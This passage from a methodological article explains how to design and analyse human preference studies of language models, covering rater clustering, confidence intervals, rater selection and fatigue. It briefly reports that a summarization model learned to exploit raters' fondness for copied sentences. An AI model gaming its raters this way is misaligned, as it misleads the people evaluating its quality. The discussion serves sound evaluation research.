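| 5 | 60 | 136 | 115 | 100 | 13.0 points |
| 10 | 30 | 81 | 65 | 55 | 17.3 points |

Small studies often collect several judgments per pair from a small panel of raters. With 100 pairs, three judgments on each, six raters, 70 percent agreement and a rater correlation of 0.03, the design effect is 1 + 0.80 + 1.47 = 3.27. The 300 judgments then carry as much information as about 92 independent ones, and the minimum detectable difference is 14.6 points.

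*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the same trade-off for automatic tests, where a model can answer each question several times. In its example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds. The same arithmetic applies to human judgments if the share of people who prefer the new model is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across pairs, which gives a raw agreement of 67 percent between two raters. A second judgment of every pair would then cut the variance by a third, while using those judgments on new pairs would cut it by half.

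How far to repeat judgments when new pairs are expensive depends on the relative costs. The most economical number of judgments per pair is:

k = √[(cost of a pair ÷ cost of a judgment) × (1 − pair correlation) ÷ pair correlation]

At 70 percent agreement, this gives about 1.2 judgments per pair when a pair costs as much as a judgment, and 3.9 when it costs ten times as much. Ordinary prompts answered by language models cost little to produce, so one judgment per pair is close to the best choice. To estimate agreement, a study needs a second person to judge only some of the pairs. With 100 pairs judged by two people each, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

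Evidence from translation supports spreading ratings over more documents. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages from professional translators. Three translators rated every document, so the researchers could draw smaller artificial studies from the data and check how often significant differences in one study kept their direction in another. Results were consistently more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents. The researchers caution that this may not hold for less expert raters or other kinds of rating.

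Stability also improved greatly when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, because a strict rater then lowered every system's scores alike. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), an earlier translation study, recommends this where possible. A win-rate study has this benefit automatically, since each rater compares both answers directly.

The design effect assumes that raters do equal amounts of work. If they don't, the variance formula should use a smaller effective number of raters, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the judgments. If one of ten raters does half the work and the others split the rest equally, the rater variance is the same as with 3.6 raters doing equal work. Riley and colleagues recommend equal workloads, although their evidence was mixed. Balanced studies were more stable for English–German translation, but highly unbalanced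 ones were more stable for English–Chinese, where raters agreed more about the overall ranking and less about individual documents.

### Why some research favours more than ten raters per item

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They find that the smallest adequate budget almost always involves more than ten ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a general audience, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough.

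Pandita and colleagues simulated human labels for items such as social media comments, which people might call toxic or harmless. They also simulated two models that label the same items. Model A's labels had the same distribution as the human ones, and model B's were slightly distorted. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of labels per item to find the smallest total number of labels that could show A was better. This task is different from estimating a win rate.

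They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy compares each model's most common label with the most common human label. Total variation compares the full distributions, so a model scores well if it calls a comment toxic about as often as people do. The table shows the smallest total number of labels that gave a significant result at one level of distortion, with the number of labels per item in parentheses.

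| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (120 per item) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1 per item) | 500 (80 per item) |
| Offensive language in 21 countries | 2,500 (2 per item) | 1,000 (140 per item) |
| Job-related tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1 per item) | 250 (40 per item) |
| Job-related tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100 per item) | 250 (240 per item) |

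Testing whether a model matches the distribution of human labels requires many labels per item, because a single label reveals almost nothing about how people are divided. Suppose that, for each comment in a set, 70 percent of people call it toxic. A model that labels each comment "toxic" 70 percent of the time matches the human distribution, but it agrees with a single human label only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always answers "toxic" agrees 70 percent of the time. With one label per comment, the second model therefore scores higher even though it matches the distribution less well, and adding more comments doesn't fix this.

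A win rate doesn't have this problem because it is a simple average. One judgment is a poor estimate of how people divide on a pair, but errors in the two directions cancel out over many pairs. Researchers therefore need many raters per pair to measure how divided people are on each pair, but not to find which model wins more often overall. Even in the simulations, one or two labels per item worked best for accuracy on four of the five datasets.

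Some of the recommended designs would also be risky in practice. At 120 labels per comment, 1,000 labels cover only about eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because model B's labels are distorted to a similar degree on every comment. A real model may be better on some kinds of prompt and worse on others, and eight prompts would show little of that variation.

### What happens when researchers ignore who gave each judgment

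The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated every label as if it came from a new person. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured the effect of this assumption. They took data that recorded which rater gave each label and resampled it in different ways.

One method chose raters at random and kept each rater's labels together across items. Another chose raters separately for every item, which broke up any consistent tendency in a rater's labels. On the chatbot safety data, where 123 people had rated all 350 conversations, a comparison of accuracy with 5,000 labels had a p-value of 0.045 under the first method and 0.019 under the second. When the difference between the models was smaller, it was significant with 25,000 labels under the second method, but not even with 50,000 under the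 first.

Each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20 toxic comments. Preserving the batches raised the smallest adequate total for accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500. The researchers tested only totals of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

These results concern labels rather than win rates, but a win-rate study makes the same mistake if it treats 300 judgments from six raters as judgments from 300 people. A paper should release anonymous identifiers for the rater and the pair with every judgment so that others can check the analysis.

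### The Wilson interval and ties

The simplest interval calculates the standard error from the observed win rate. The Wilson interval includes every candidate for the true win rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. For 60 wins in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 50.2 to 69.1 percent and the simple interval from 50.4 to 69.6 percent. For 20 wins in 20, the simple interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 percent.

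Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested simple and Wilson 95 percent intervals on simulated scores from small benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, the simple intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time, while the Wilson intervals were close to 95. The simulated scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the simple interval is least accurate near those extremes. With 100 judgments and a true win rate of 50 percent, both intervals contain the true rate 94.3 percent of the time. The Wilson interval is a better default, but it changes little when the win rate is near 50 percent, and it still assumes that judgments are independent.

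The treatment of ties changes both the win rate and its interval. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, discarding ties gives a win rate of 62.5 percent, with an interval of about 52 to 73 percent. Counting ties as half wins gives a win rate of 60 percent, with an interval of about 51 to 69 percent. The two results are almost equally strong evidence that the true win rate is above 50 percent, because the observed rate is 2.3 standard errors above 50 percent in both cases.

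The half-win interval should be computed from the actual variance of the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, which is 0.19 here. The usual formula for wins and losses would give a variance of 0.24, making the interval slightly too wide. Miller points out the same error in published intervals for other fractional scores.

The error can also inflate the estimated sample size. When Lee counted ties as half wins, the 10th-percentile margin on Chatbot Arena fell from 13.3 to 10.5 points, and his estimate of the judgments needed rose from 186 to 300. But the 186 excludes ties, and he calculated the 300 with the formula for wins and losses. If about 21 percent of judgments are ties, which would explain the smaller margin, both methods need about 235 judgments, including ties.

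The choice between discarding ties and counting them as half wins matters more when raters differ in how readily they call a tie. Discarding ties gives raters who call them often less influence on the win rate, while counting them as half wins gives every judgment equal weight. Researchers should choose one method in advance and report the numbers of wins, ties and losses so that readers can calculate the win rate the other way.

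### Clustering by pair

When several people judge the same pair, the simplest correction is to average their judgments and treat each pair's average as one observation. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these averages divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Miller's more general formula, the clustered standard error, also works when some pairs have more judgments than others. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every two judgments of the same pair. The term is positive when both judgments fall on the same side of the overall average.

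On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that correcting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05. The design effect was therefore about 9, so nine questions provided about as much information as one independent question.

Lee applied the same correction to Chatbot Arena, allowing for any correlation between votes on the same prompt, and found no effect. The median ratio of the corrected to the ordinary figure was 1.000. He concluded that differences are hard to detect because margins are small rather than because of dependence between votes.

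This result was almost guaranteed because, among model pairs with at least 200 votes, more than 99.9 percent of prompts had only one vote, and the clustered formula gives the ordinary answer when every cluster contains one judgment. The check shows that repeated prompts aren't a problem on the Arena, but it provides no evidence about studies in which several people judge each pair. Lee also didn't cluster by voter. Repeat voters may have little effect on a public website with many users, but the same can't be assumed for six raters who each give 50 judgments.

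Having only one vote per prompt on the Arena also weakens Lee's finding that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt there as on MT-Bench. With one vote, a prompt's observed win rate is always 0 or 100 percent, so his calculation counts all the randomness in individual votes as differences between prompts. Many MT-Bench prompts have several judgments, and averaging them removes some of that randomness.

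Lee calculated how correlation between judgments affects the number needed. Detecting a margin of 5 points with 90 percent power takes 1,051 independent judgments, and a correlation of just 0.001 made that target unreachable. The calculation assumes that every judgment is correlated with every other, as if one rater had made them all. At that correlation, one rater can never provide the equivalent of more than 1,000 independent judgments, but 30 raters could provide up to 30,000.

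### Intervals that allow for differences between raters

Clustering by pair treats the raters as fixed, so the interval is too narrow whenever the raters are a small sample of the people the study is about. The two-way bootstrap accounts for variation among both pairs and raters. It draws a new set of pairs and a new set of raters from the data, with repeats allowed, and calculates the win rate from the judgments those raters gave on those pairs. After thousands of repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results. The May 2026 follow-up used this kind of resampling for the chatbot safety data.

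With few raters, the bootstrap can't show how much a new panel might differ. Its interval may be too narrow because it understates the rater variance by a factor of (raters − 1) ÷ raters and ignores the uncertainty in estimating that variance from a few people. If rater differences made up nearly all the uncertainty, a 95 percent interval would contain the true win rate about 85 percent of the time with five raters, 88 percent with seven, 90 percent with ten and 93 percent with 20. When all raters judge all pairs, the interval may instead be too wide, because the bootstrap can duplicate a judgment through its rater, its pair or both, and so counts the remaining variance almost three times.

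A logistic mixed model estimates the sources of variance separately:

log-odds of choosing the new model = overall preference + pair effect + rater effect

The model assumes that pair effects and rater effects each follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and it estimates their variances along with the overall preference. *PLURAL* (2026) used this approach for a blind comparison by participants in India, Brazil and Japan. It allowed for differences between participants, questions and countries, and estimated a 66 percent preference for the new model. But three countries are far too few to estimate how much countries vary. A separate analysis by country is easier to interpret. It found a preference of 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the difference from 50 percent was not significant.

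The overall preference estimated by a mixed model is for a typical rater judging a typical pair, so it is usually further from 50 percent than the average win rate. If the model gives 66 percent and the pair and rater variances sum to 2, the average win rate is about 62 percent. A paper should state which figure it reports.

The analyst also has to include the right effects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on mixed models, shows that a single model can reproduce Miller's clustered formula, but only with the correct structure. The paper's first attempt at one analysis lacked that structure. A study that compares three or more systems needs more than one effect per rater, because a rater may especially like one system's style. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service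 Calls* (2026) therefore included effects for each listener's view of each system and for any tendency to choose the first or second recording.

Mixed models also become unreliable with few raters. Suppose six raters give 50 judgments each and the true rater correlation is 0.03. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, would estimate the rater variance as zero about one time in five. In those cases, the interval would be about as narrow as if all 300 judgments were independent. An estimate of zero from a small panel is weak evidence that raters don't differ, so researchers should also report an interval that assumes a plausible correlation.

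The simplest remedy for a small panel is to give every rater a different set of pairs. Each rater's win rate is then an independent observation, and a t-interval on these win rates accounts for variation from prompts, raters and chance. Its multiplier is 2.78 for five raters, 2.45 for seven, 2.26 for ten and 2.05 for 30, instead of 1.96, because the spread of the win rates is only roughly known. If all raters judge the same pairs, the interval still covers differences between raters but leaves out the prompt variance.

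| Method | What it allows for | With fewer than about ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval | Chance in independent judgments | Too narrow if raters give many judgments each |
| Clustering by pair | Chance and prompts | Too narrow for the same reason |
| Two-way bootstrap | Chance, prompts and raters | Unreliable, and too narrow if raters differ greatly |
| Logistic mixed model | Chance, prompts and raters | Unreliable if the estimated rater variance is zero or the interval uses 1.96 |
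| t-interval on raters' win rates, separate pairs | Chance, prompts and raters | Usable but wide |

Direct tests of these methods on small panels of raters are scarce. The closest evidence comes from Bowyer and colleagues, who simulated benchmarks with clustered questions. With few questions, clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, while a Bayesian model with the correct clusters performed well. That model had an advantage because its starting assumptions matched how the researchers generated the data.

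### The story-writing study in full

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows how much the interval can depend on the method used to compute it. Seven readers each judged the same 20 pairs of stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and 84 of their 140 choices, or 60.0 percent, favoured GPT-5. The table gives the interval from several methods. Every row except the last is calculated from the paper's published figures.

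| Method | 95% interval for GPT-5's win rate |
|---|---|
| Simple interval | 51.9% to 68.1% |
| Wilson interval | 51.7% to 67.7% |
| Adjusted for shared pairs | 51.2% to 68.8% |
| Adjusted for shared readers, using 1.96 | 46% to 74% |
| Adjusted for shared readers, using 2.45 for seven readers | 43% to 77% |
| Mixed model, as published | 43.4% to 77.5% |

Having several readers judge the same pairs made little difference because the readers hardly agreed on which stories were better. The paper reports a pair correlation of 0.030 across all its match-ups. With seven judgments per pair, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.030 = 1.18, so the 140 judgments are equivalent to about 119 independent ones.

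Sharing readers mattered much more. In the mixed model, the estimated reader variance was 0.49, a standard deviation of 0.70 in log-odds. A reader one standard deviation above the average would choose GPT-5 about 76 percent of the time, and one equally far below would choose it about 44 percent of the time. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 between judgments by the same reader. Each reader gave 20 judgments, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.10 = 2.9, and the 140 judgments are worth only about 48 independent ones. Using a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.96, because there were only seven readers, gives almost exactly the published interval.

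The model estimated the pair variance for this match-up as zero. The 20 pairs may still have differed in how close they were, but the data weren't enough to distinguish real differences between pairs from chance. The reader variance is also uncertain, since an estimate from seven people could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

In the other two match-ups, GPT-5 with more reasoning effort won 62.9 percent of judgments against GPT-4o, with an interval from 45.7 to 80.8, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, won 42.9 percent against DeepSeek-V3, with an interval from 27.4 to 57.5. None of the three overall results was significant.

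Readers also compared the stories on five specific qualities, which gave 18 results in total. The mixed model's interval excluded 50 percent for five of the 18 results, including emotional impact, where GPT-5 won 70.7 percent (58.4 to 83.3). The intervals don't correct for testing 18 results, and one of the five had a lower bound of just 50.1 percent.

As a check, the researchers ran two one-way bootstraps. Resampling only the readers gave five intervals that excluded 50 percent, the same number as the mixed model. Resampling only the pairs gave ten such intervals. In at least 99.9 percent of the pair resamples, GPT-5 won more than half the judgments against GPT-4o. A paper that reported only the pair bootstrap would have made GPT-5's lead look nearly certain.

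The researchers also removed one reader at a time, which changed the win rate across all 420 overall judgments by at most 4.1 points. They take this as evidence that no individual drove the results. But if all seven readers had shared the same tastes, removing one would typically have changed the win rate by only about 1 point, so the check also confirms how much their tastes differed.

The paper gives a minimum detectable difference of about 13 points for a single match-up, but that figure accounts only for shared pairs. Including the reader correlation of 0.10 raises it to about 20 points, so a study of this design would probably miss a true win rate of 60 percent.

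Even with unlimited stories, the same seven readers would have given an interval of about 46 to 74 percent. Dividing the same 140 judgments among 28 readers, with five pairs each, would have given an interval of about 50 to 70 percent. To detect a 60 percent win rate with 80 percent power, the study would have needed about 29 readers judging 20 pairs each (580 judgments) or about 55 readers judging five pairs each (275 judgments). Both calculations assume that the pair variance really is zero, so the true requirements are probably somewhat higher.

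## Recruiting raters and limiting fatigue

More judgments give a more precise estimate of how often people like the raters would prefer a model's answers. If the model's users would choose differently, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. Tired raters also make careless errors, which pull the win rate towards 50 percent, and take shortcuts such as choosing the longer answer, which can push it either way.

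### Why more judgments don't remove selection bias

Suppose a new model's future users are equally likely to prefer it or the old model, but a study's raters favour the new one 55 percent of the time, perhaps because they are younger or more used to chatbots. The study will show a significant lead for the new model about a quarter of the time with 200 independent judgments, and more than 99 percent of the time with 2,000. The chance that the 95 percent interval includes the users' true rate of 50 percent falls from about 70 percent to less than 1 percent.

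Weighting each group's win rate by its share of users helps only if the study includes every important group. If experts make up a tenth of the users and prefer the new model 30 percent of the time, while everyone else prefers it 57 percent of the time, the win rate among users is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 57, or about 54 percent.

### Where raters come from

Students and colleagues are easy to recruit and instruct, but they tend to have similar educations and may know what the researchers hope to find. Removing the models' names doesn't fully blind a colleague who has read hundreds of the new model's answers and recognizes its style.

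Crowd workers, whom researchers hire through websites such as Prolific, are more varied and available in large numbers. They usually get little training, and those who earn a fixed amount per task earn more by rushing.

Contractors cost more but can be trained for weeks. Stiennon and colleagues hired theirs through the freelancing website Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. These raters didn't resemble the general public. Of the 21 who answered an optional survey, 45 percent were American and 30 percent Filipino, and none was 60 or older.

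Domain experts notice mistakes that other people miss, but they are expensive, and their professional standards may differ from what ordinary users want. For example, a study needs lawyers to judge whether a model gives sounder legal advice, but clients to judge whether that advice is easier for them to follow.

### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

Studies in which different groups judge the same texts give the clearest evidence that the choice of raters matters. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and graduates of top American writing programs to imitate 50 famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific compared the AI and human excerpts without knowing which was which. In a second round, the AI was a version of ChatGPT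 further trained on an author's complete works.

| AI excerpts | Question | AI win rate, trained writers | AI win rate, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples only | Writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions and examples only | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Further training on the author | Writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Further training on the author | Closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

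The first two rows are calculated from the published odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds of winning. The ratio of 8.16 for style in the last row therefore corresponds to a win rate of 74 percent. Treating it as ordinary odds would give 89 percent.

On writing quality in the first round, the two groups reached opposite conclusions. The 95 percent intervals for the AI's win rate, converted in the same way, run from about 20 to 35 percent among the trained writers and from 55 to 59 percent among the general readers. A study with only general readers would have found a precise and highly significant win for the AI, and adding more of them would have made the estimate more precise. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs (kappa was 0.08), but as a group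 they clearly preferred the AI's writing.

The trained writers weren't neutral judges either. They had written the human excerpts, and although none judged their own, they may have favoured the kind of prose their programs teach. The models in the first round date from 2024, so the study is better evidence about readers than about how well AI writes now.

The choice of raters also changes how much a training method seems to help. Further training raised the AI's win rate on quality by about 31 points among the trained writers and 13 among the general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which analyses majority votes from a similar design, reports gains of 44.9 points among experts and 12.9 among lay readers. The paper suggests that the training removed clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognize AI text.

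*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists four earlier comparisons of AI and human writing. The AI did better in both studies with average readers and in neither study with literary experts. The type of reader may not explain all of this difference, because the studies also used different AI systems and human writers of different standing.

### Raters who didn't supply the training data

A study will probably overstate the quality of a preference-optimized model if its raters are the same people whose choices trained the model. Ziegler and colleagues called this practice "perilous". A high win rate would show that the model had learned what these raters choose, but not that their choices capture what the researchers care about. Training also rewards the model for exploiting the raters' quirks.

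Ziegler and colleagues had this problem. According to Stiennon and colleagues, their raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text, so the model learned to copy heavily. The raters thought its summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

The remedy is to evaluate the model with raters who took no part in its training. Ideally they should also come from a different source, because new raters from the same company, with the same instructions, may share the old raters' habits.

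A small study has too few judgments to show that old and new raters have the same preferences, so it is better to collect all the judgments from new raters.

### Attention checks and repeated pairs

An attention check is a pair with an obvious right answer. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), raters chose which of two layouts was closer to a reference, and one pair for each of the five references included an empty layout. Someone who clicks at random will pass one check half the time, but all five only 3 percent of the time.

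Passing an attention check shows that a rater was looking at the screen, but the rater may still have made the difficult choices carelessly. For *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight political science studies in which people chose between two profiles, such as candidates for office. When the same choice came up twice within moments, people picked the same profile only about 75 percent of the time. They found substantial error even among highly attentive respondents.

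Repeated pairs measure this inconsistency directly, but assessing one person takes many of them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, for a total of 15 to 20 repeats per person. At those rates, each rater would have to judge about 190 to 400 items, far more than in most small studies. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. A rater who repeats their choice 75 percent of the time in the long run will match on 12 or fewer of the 20 about one time in ten.

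A small study can pool the repeats across raters instead. If 12 raters each repeat five pairs, the panel's self-agreement has a standard error of about 5.6 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a fairly consistent panel from one that is close to guessing, but not to identify careless raters.

Repeats also can't reveal that raters understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own choices perfectly. Asking a few raters to explain their choices during a pilot is a better way to find these differences.

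### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of keeping only consistent raters. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each rater, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They treated raters with higher ratios as less consistent.

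The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. **Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority label, harmful or not, on 18.6 percent of prompts.** A simulation in an appendix drew five raters for each prompt and counted a rating above 50 as harmful. The label changed on 17 prompts when the simulation drew only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 when it drew only from the less consistent half.

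The two halves gave different average ratings, which would not be expected if inconsistency were only random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to make permissive judgments, and that counting all raters equally biases the result in that direction. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so researchers can't avoid it by selecting raters on these traits.

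The result shows that the choice of raters can determine the label, but not that the consistent raters are right. Two prompts on the same theme may differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 varies more within the theme than someone who rates both at 95, so the measure may treat careful distinctions as inconsistency. It may also make strict raters look consistent, because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

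The same paper has stronger evidence of carelessness from identical items. In another dataset, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. There were 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange clearly different scores. Most involved material like this, which gives people little reason to prefer anything. Pairs of equally good answers also give raters little reason to choose one over the other.

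Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, found that leaving out workers who agreed less often with others didn't improve their reward model. Choices raters made with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but still better to include than to omit.

Dropping weaker raters may achieve little when their errors are random, because the loss of data can offset the gain in accuracy. Suppose the new model is better on 60 percent of pairs. Good raters identify the better answer 80 percent of the time and give 200 judgments, while weaker raters identify it 65 percent of the time and give 100. The expected win rate from all 300 judgments is 55 percent, which is 1.73 standard errors above an even split. Dropping the weaker raters raises the expected win rate to 56 percent, but with only 200 judgments that is 1.70 standard errors above an even split.

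Stiennon and colleagues had already removed their worst raters. New recruits had to reach a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers, who also dismissed the lowest performers as the project went on. The study's result therefore shows only that filtering an already selected group further didn't help a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve one. In both cases, the effect of filtering depends on whether the excluded raters make random mistakes or lean in a particular direction. If they lean, removing them changes the result, and researchers need a reason other than consistency to believe the new result is better.

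### Why selecting for agreement can mislead

Screening raters on agreement is riskier than screening them on attention, because a careful rater may disagree with the majority as a matter of taste. Suppose the new model's answers are always more detailed. Suppose also that 60 percent of people like detail and choose those answers 90 percent of the time, while the other 40 percent prefer brevity and choose them 20 percent of the time.

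| Raters | Win rate of the new model | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 62% | 53% |
| Only people who like detail | 90% | 82% |

If researchers drop the raters who often disagree with the majority, they remove those who prefer brevity. Raw agreement then rises from poor to excellent and the win rate also rises, although the models and their users have not changed. The second row describes only 60 percent of the users, even though it looks like the better study.

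Selecting raters who agree with the researchers has a similar effect. Stiennon and colleagues did this because they had defined a good summary by their own judgment and wanted raters to apply that standard. Their win rates therefore estimate what people trained in that standard would choose, which may differ from what Reddit users would choose.

Raters can agree closely on a scale that doesn't work. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. On a sound scale, a comment has to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than to get "agree". For the question about violence, the statistical thresholds between the response levels were out of order, yet the models agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.758). The same logic applies to human raters.

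The safest rules for excluding raters rely on checks that any careful person would pass, whichever model they prefer, such as noticing that one answer is empty or off topic. Researchers should set these rules before they see the win rate and report the result with and without the excluded raters.

### Signs of fatigue

Tired raters may answer faster, choose the same side many times in a row, favour whichever answer comes first, or contradict their earlier choices. Each of these signs can also have a cause other than fatigue.

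The most detailed record is in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over about ten weeks. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Runs of identical labels grew longer, clearly for two of the three students, and the typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9.

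Faster rating didn't explain the decline in agreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off. People also get faster with practice, so a rater who takes half as long on the fortieth pair as on the first may simply have learned the task. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite crowdsourcing research in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session while the time per label fell.

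In the Setswana project, timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the longer gaps in later batches to university deadlines. But near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were talking to each other, even though the software hid their labels. If so, the early figures were too high, and agreement later fell partly because the students went back to working independently.

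Survey research on a task closer to a win-rate study is more reassuring. In experiments from 2015, more than 6,500 people each made 30 choices between two hypothetical presidential candidates. In the larger of two groups, a candidate's party shifted the probability of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. Education shifted it by 19, 15 and 14 points in the same choices. If people had started clicking at random, both effects would have shrunk towards zero.

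Neither result applies directly to comparing AI answers. The students sorted single tweets into categories over many weeks, while the survey respondents compared short tables of facts in one sitting. Two 400-word answers take more than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so reading 30 pairs would take more than an hour and a half. The candidate experiments show that people can make 30 quick choices without becoming exhausted, but they don't show that raters could do the same with 30 pairs of long answers.

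### Random errors and shortcuts

Fatigue makes random errors more common, which shrinks the margin further. Suppose raters, when careful, prefer the new model's answer on 60 percent of pairs. In the first half of a session they record the wrong choice 15 percent of the time, and in the second half, when they are tired, 30 percent of the time:

first half: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 57%

second half: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 54%

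The tired judgments contain only about a third as much information as the fresh ones. After 100 fresh judgments, the expected win rate is 1.4 standard errors above an even split. Adding 100 tired judgments raises this to about 1.56, while adding 100 fresh ones would raise it to 1.98. The change would be detectable from self-agreement, which would fall from about 75 percent in the first half to 58 percent in the second.

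Clayton and colleagues use the same model of random swaps to correct survey results. The software package projoint, made for such surveys, needs only one repeated choice per person. For a win rate, the correction divides the observed margin by √(2R − 1), where R is the rate at which people repeat their own choices. The standard error grows by the same factor, and uncertainty about R increases it further, so the correction can't make a non-significant result significant.

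Shortcuts behave differently because they can favour one model. Suppose careful raters would be evenly divided, but a fifth of all judgments come from people who just pick the longer answer, and the new model's answer is longer in 80 percent of pairs:

win rate = 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 80% = 56%

If the new model's answer were longer in only 20 percent of pairs, the win rate would be 44 percent. The shortcut can even reverse a real preference. If careful raters favoured this more concise model 54 percent of the time, its expected win rate in the study would be only 47.2 percent.

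In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, people chose the longer answer in 60.2 percent of comparisons. Some of those choices may reflect useful extra content, so reversing the lengths, as Yang and colleagues did, is a stronger test of whether raters use length as a shortcut.

Position preference is easier to deal with. Suppose a fifth of judgments go to the first answer regardless of content, and raters are otherwise evenly divided. The new model will win 60 percent of comparisons if it always comes first, but 50 percent if it comes first in exactly half the pairs. Balancing the positions turns the bias into random error. The position preference still shrinks real margins by a fifth, so a true preference of 60 percent is measured as 58.

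Randomizing sides also makes position preference measurable, because raters without one should choose the left answer about half the time. In a study of 300 independent judgments, 168 or more left choices would be significant evidence of a left preference. If the excess comes from raters automatically choosing the left answer, 168 left choices (56 percent) imply that about 12 percent of all judgments were automatic.

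In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual raters chose option A between 52.8 and 70.0 percent of the time. This would point to a position preference only if chance had decided which item was option A. The share of comparisons that raters called ties ranged from zero to 25.7 percent, and raters who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

Similar caution applies to runs of identical choices. When the sides are randomized, a careful rater judging 50 pairs has about a 4 percent chance of choosing the same side ten or more times in a row. In a panel of 12 such raters, the chance that at least one will do so is about 39 percent. A long run is therefore a reason to look at a rater's other checks, but it is not enough to exclude the person.

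### Safeguards for a small study

The simplest protection against fatigue is to give each rater less work. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, or dividing longer ones into small portions, along with practice rounds in which participants can ask questions. A bigger panel reduces each rater's workload and also reduces the rater variance. In *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, about 65 raters contributed to each evaluation of 800 pairs, or roughly 12 pairs each if they shared the work equally.

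Each rater should also see the pairs in a different random order. If everyone compares the new model with one rival first and another rival last, fatigue will make the second rival look closer in quality to the new model than it is. Random ordering spreads the tired judgments evenly across both comparisons.

The researchers can then compare results from the first and second halves of the sessions, although a small study can detect only large changes. With 150 independent judgments in each half, the smallest detectable difference between the two win rates is about 16 points. Repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped provides further evidence, because a rater who always picks the left answer will appear to change preference every time.

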